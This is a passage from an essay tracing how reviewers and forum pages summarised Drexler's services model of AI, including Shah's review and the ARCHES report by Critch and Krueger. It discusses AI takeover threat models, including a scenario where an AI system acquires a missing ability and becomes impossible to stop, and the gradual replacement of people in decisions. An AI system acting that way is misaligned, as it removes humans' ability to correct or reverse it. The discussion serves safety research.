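The review has a separate section on forecasting, which covers the debate over how suddenly AI will improve. Shah did not put Drexler's model there, even though he had told a commenter that it was mostly a prediction. His choice makes sense in a survey of arguments, because the forecast mattered to alignment researchers for what it implied about risk. But it also separated Drexler's account of rapid, automated research from the directly relevant debate about the speed of progress.

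Shah explained some points better than in his original summary. He wrote that the model "does not necessarily suggest we will be safe", only that the traditional risks are less likely than people had thought, while other risks that emerge from many systems may be greater. In 2019 he had said the model suggested there would be no AGI agents, and the new wording is closer to Drexler's. He also gave the argument for recursive improvement of the technology in one sentence and distinguished this from an agent improving itself.

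Shah also made clear that Drexler allows for systems that can learn in many domains. On Shah's account, these systems will specialise for efficiency, much as he had specialised in AI research and not plumbing, and so "will only be competent at a small subset of domains". Later foundation models fit this description poorly.

The criticism Shah included was his own argument for end-to-end training and integrated agents. He replied that coordination can integrate services and that Robin Hanson's comparison with firms counts against the criticism. He then pointed readers to the earlier debate on tool AI. He did not mention Dai's objections about the time to prepare or the order in which services would arrive, although he had spent much of the previous January answering them.

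Shah also discussed the model as a guest on the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*. The episode listed the model as one of nine topics, between interpretability research and his relative optimism about alignment. It had a separate entry from "getting AI systems to do what we want", the part of the field that works on alignment methods.

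### Absent from a neighbouring report

Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (June 2020) examines 29 research directions that might help prevent human extinction. It compares its research agenda with five earlier ones, none of them Drexler's, and does not cite him.

Andrew Critch and David Krueger almost certainly knew about the model. Critch thanks Shah, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Dennis for conversations of at least three hours each, and Ngo for comments on the text. Krueger had taken part in the discussion under Alexander's review of Drexler. They probably did not consider Drexler's report a technical agenda, which may be why they left it out. In their preface, they say they know of no technical research agenda that discusses existential risk from AI explicitly and at length, yet Drexler discusses superintelligence and world stability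 at length. Kovarik, writing in the same year, had found that the report needed a good deal of work before technical researchers could use it.

The omission is striking because Critch and Krueger start from a similar dissatisfaction. They define an AI system as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether people would call it a tool, an agent, a society of machines or none of these. They rely on the concept of "prepotence" rather than superintelligence, partly because Bostrom seems to assume something like rational agency in his arguments about superintelligence. A technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, and people could not stop or reverse the change even if they all agreed to try. A collection of services could be prepotent even if no system in it aimed for that outcome.

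In one of Critch and Krueger's scenarios, Group A runs a powerful AI system that manages machine learning development online but lacks one important cognitive ability. Group B releases an open-source algorithm, and Group A's system learns about it and uses it to gain the missing ability. The system becomes prepotent, and no team is solely responsible. This is roughly the kind of automated research Drexler described, but here the danger comes from uncoordinated improvements spreading between groups. The scenario is a reason to think such research might be harder to control without a single developer.

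"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" (ARCHES) gives Drexler's readers a clearer way to describe who uses the services. It calls assigning a task to AI "delegation" and classifies each case by the number of people, then the number of AI systems. A client who consults several competing services is engaged in single/multi delegation, and several governments that rely on many security systems are engaged in multi/multi delegation. Many of Drexler's examples are single/multi, while his scheme for defending the world is multi/multi.

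Critch and Krueger think that once one person can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, delegation will quickly come to involve many people and many systems, because other people will want a share in controlling the system, its makers will want to sell copies, and competitors will want to reproduce it. They then ask whether people could manage the result without technical preparation. As a hopeful example, they cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which countries agreed in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. As a warning, they cite the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, to which competing trading algorithms contributed. They do not predict which is the better guide, but make the value judgement that it is wise to work on the problem before the world needs the solution.

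Critch and Krueger argue for preparation more cautiously than Drexler does. They want the work to begin before powerful systems exist, so they do not need to assume a period of unopposed preparation. They offer research problems but no equivalent of Drexler's contests between simulated attackers and defenders.

Critch and Krueger are also less confident than Drexler that people will keep their place in important decisions. In one of their examples, Alice runs a small business and writes a blog to attract customers. She lets a search optimisation firm design the layout, then write the headlines when her ranking falls behind, and finally write every post. Ngo had told a similar story about a chief executive. Critch and Krueger turn the problem into a research question by asking which roles give others little or no incentive to replace a person with an AI system. A person may lose a role by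 being slower, making worse decisions or being harder to verify than a machine whose internal records others can inspect. Drexler relied on differences in speed and decision quality being unimportant at the level of strategy, but he did not have this way of testing the claim.

### Community reference pages

The Alignment Forum, a companion site to LessWrong for alignment research, groups posts on the subject under an entry titled *AI Services (CAIS)*. The users who edit it at first copied Shah's description of how researchers produce a service. They later shortened the entry to Drexler's definition of a bounded service and a contrast with "agentive AGI", which carries out open-ended goals with no time limit. They call a gradual accumulation of increasingly competent services "one model of how AI might develop", presenting it as a possible forecast without recommending it.

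The EA Forum entry calls the model "an approach to understanding superintelligence" and says it conceives of advanced AI systems as services "with an expanding set of capabilities", of which agency is an optional one. The entry correctly treats agency as optional but misdescribes the services. In Drexler's model, the whole collection has an expanding set of capabilities, while each service has a limited task. The entry doesn't mention limits, so a newcomer could take it to describe one increasingly capable system that may or may not be an agent. A later copy of the entry keeps this wording.

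The page's reading list consisted of the report and its abstract, Alexander's review, the posts by Hanson, McCluskey and Ngo, Baumann's summary and two posts by Shah. It did not include the DeepMind diagrams or Kovarik's research questions. In January 2022 an editor seems to have removed Shah's post on AI safety without goal-directed behaviour, the item that most clearly treated services as something people might choose to build. The remaining items were mostly summaries and commentary from 2019.

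LessWrong also has an annual review, in which users vote on which posts from an earlier year have lasted, so they didn't have to classify the model. Shah's second thoughts about his summary come from the review of 2019 posts, as does the comment that credited Drexler with making shared intuitions concrete but doubted that those intuitions were a good guide to AGI. That comment gives a reason to keep a work on a reading list even if its forecast proves wrong.

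### What the headings kept and lost

| Source | Place given to the model | Length | Treated as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | Last of the question-answering frameworks | Two short paragraphs and a diagram | A safety framework |
| *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* | Reading for five hypotheses | A one-line definition and scattered comments | A scenario with separate premises |
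| *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* | Sub-heading under the analysis of AI risk | Three paragraphs, and one sentence in the short version | An objection to the single-agent picture |
| Critch and Krueger | Absent from the references and related agendas | None | Not classified |
| Alignment Forum | A page of its own | A few sentences | A model of how AI might develop |
| EA Forum | A page of its own | One paragraph and a reading list | An approach to understanding superintelligence |

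Reviewers most consistently repeated Drexler's claim that general ability need not belong to a single agent, and every description in the table includes some version of it. Drexler did not begin there. According to his report's contents list, the introduction follows a summary and covers the direction of AI development, R&D automation, recursive improvement, and finally services as a form of general intelligence. Reviewers reversed this order because their readers already thought of AGI as an agent, and the model was easiest to explain as the opposite.

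R&D automation therefore became a minor point. Cottier and Shah gave it two of their five questions and Shah gave it a sentence in his review, but Everitt and colleagues mentioned only that services may train other services, and the current forum definitions omit it. Without it, Drexler seems to predict little more than a world with many specialised programs. The claim that services will come *before* agents was also partly lost. The question about the first AGI preserves some of it, but the other descriptions contrast services with agents without saying which will arrive first, which makes the forecast much harder to check.

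None of the descriptions includes the period of unopposed preparation or the security services that would hold later agents in check. The first summaries had already cut this material heavily, and there was little reason to restore it in surveys of technical alignment, since it concerns surveillance, defence and agreement between states. It would have suited Critch and Krueger's discussion of how multiple people can safely share control of multiple AI systems, but they did not cite the report.
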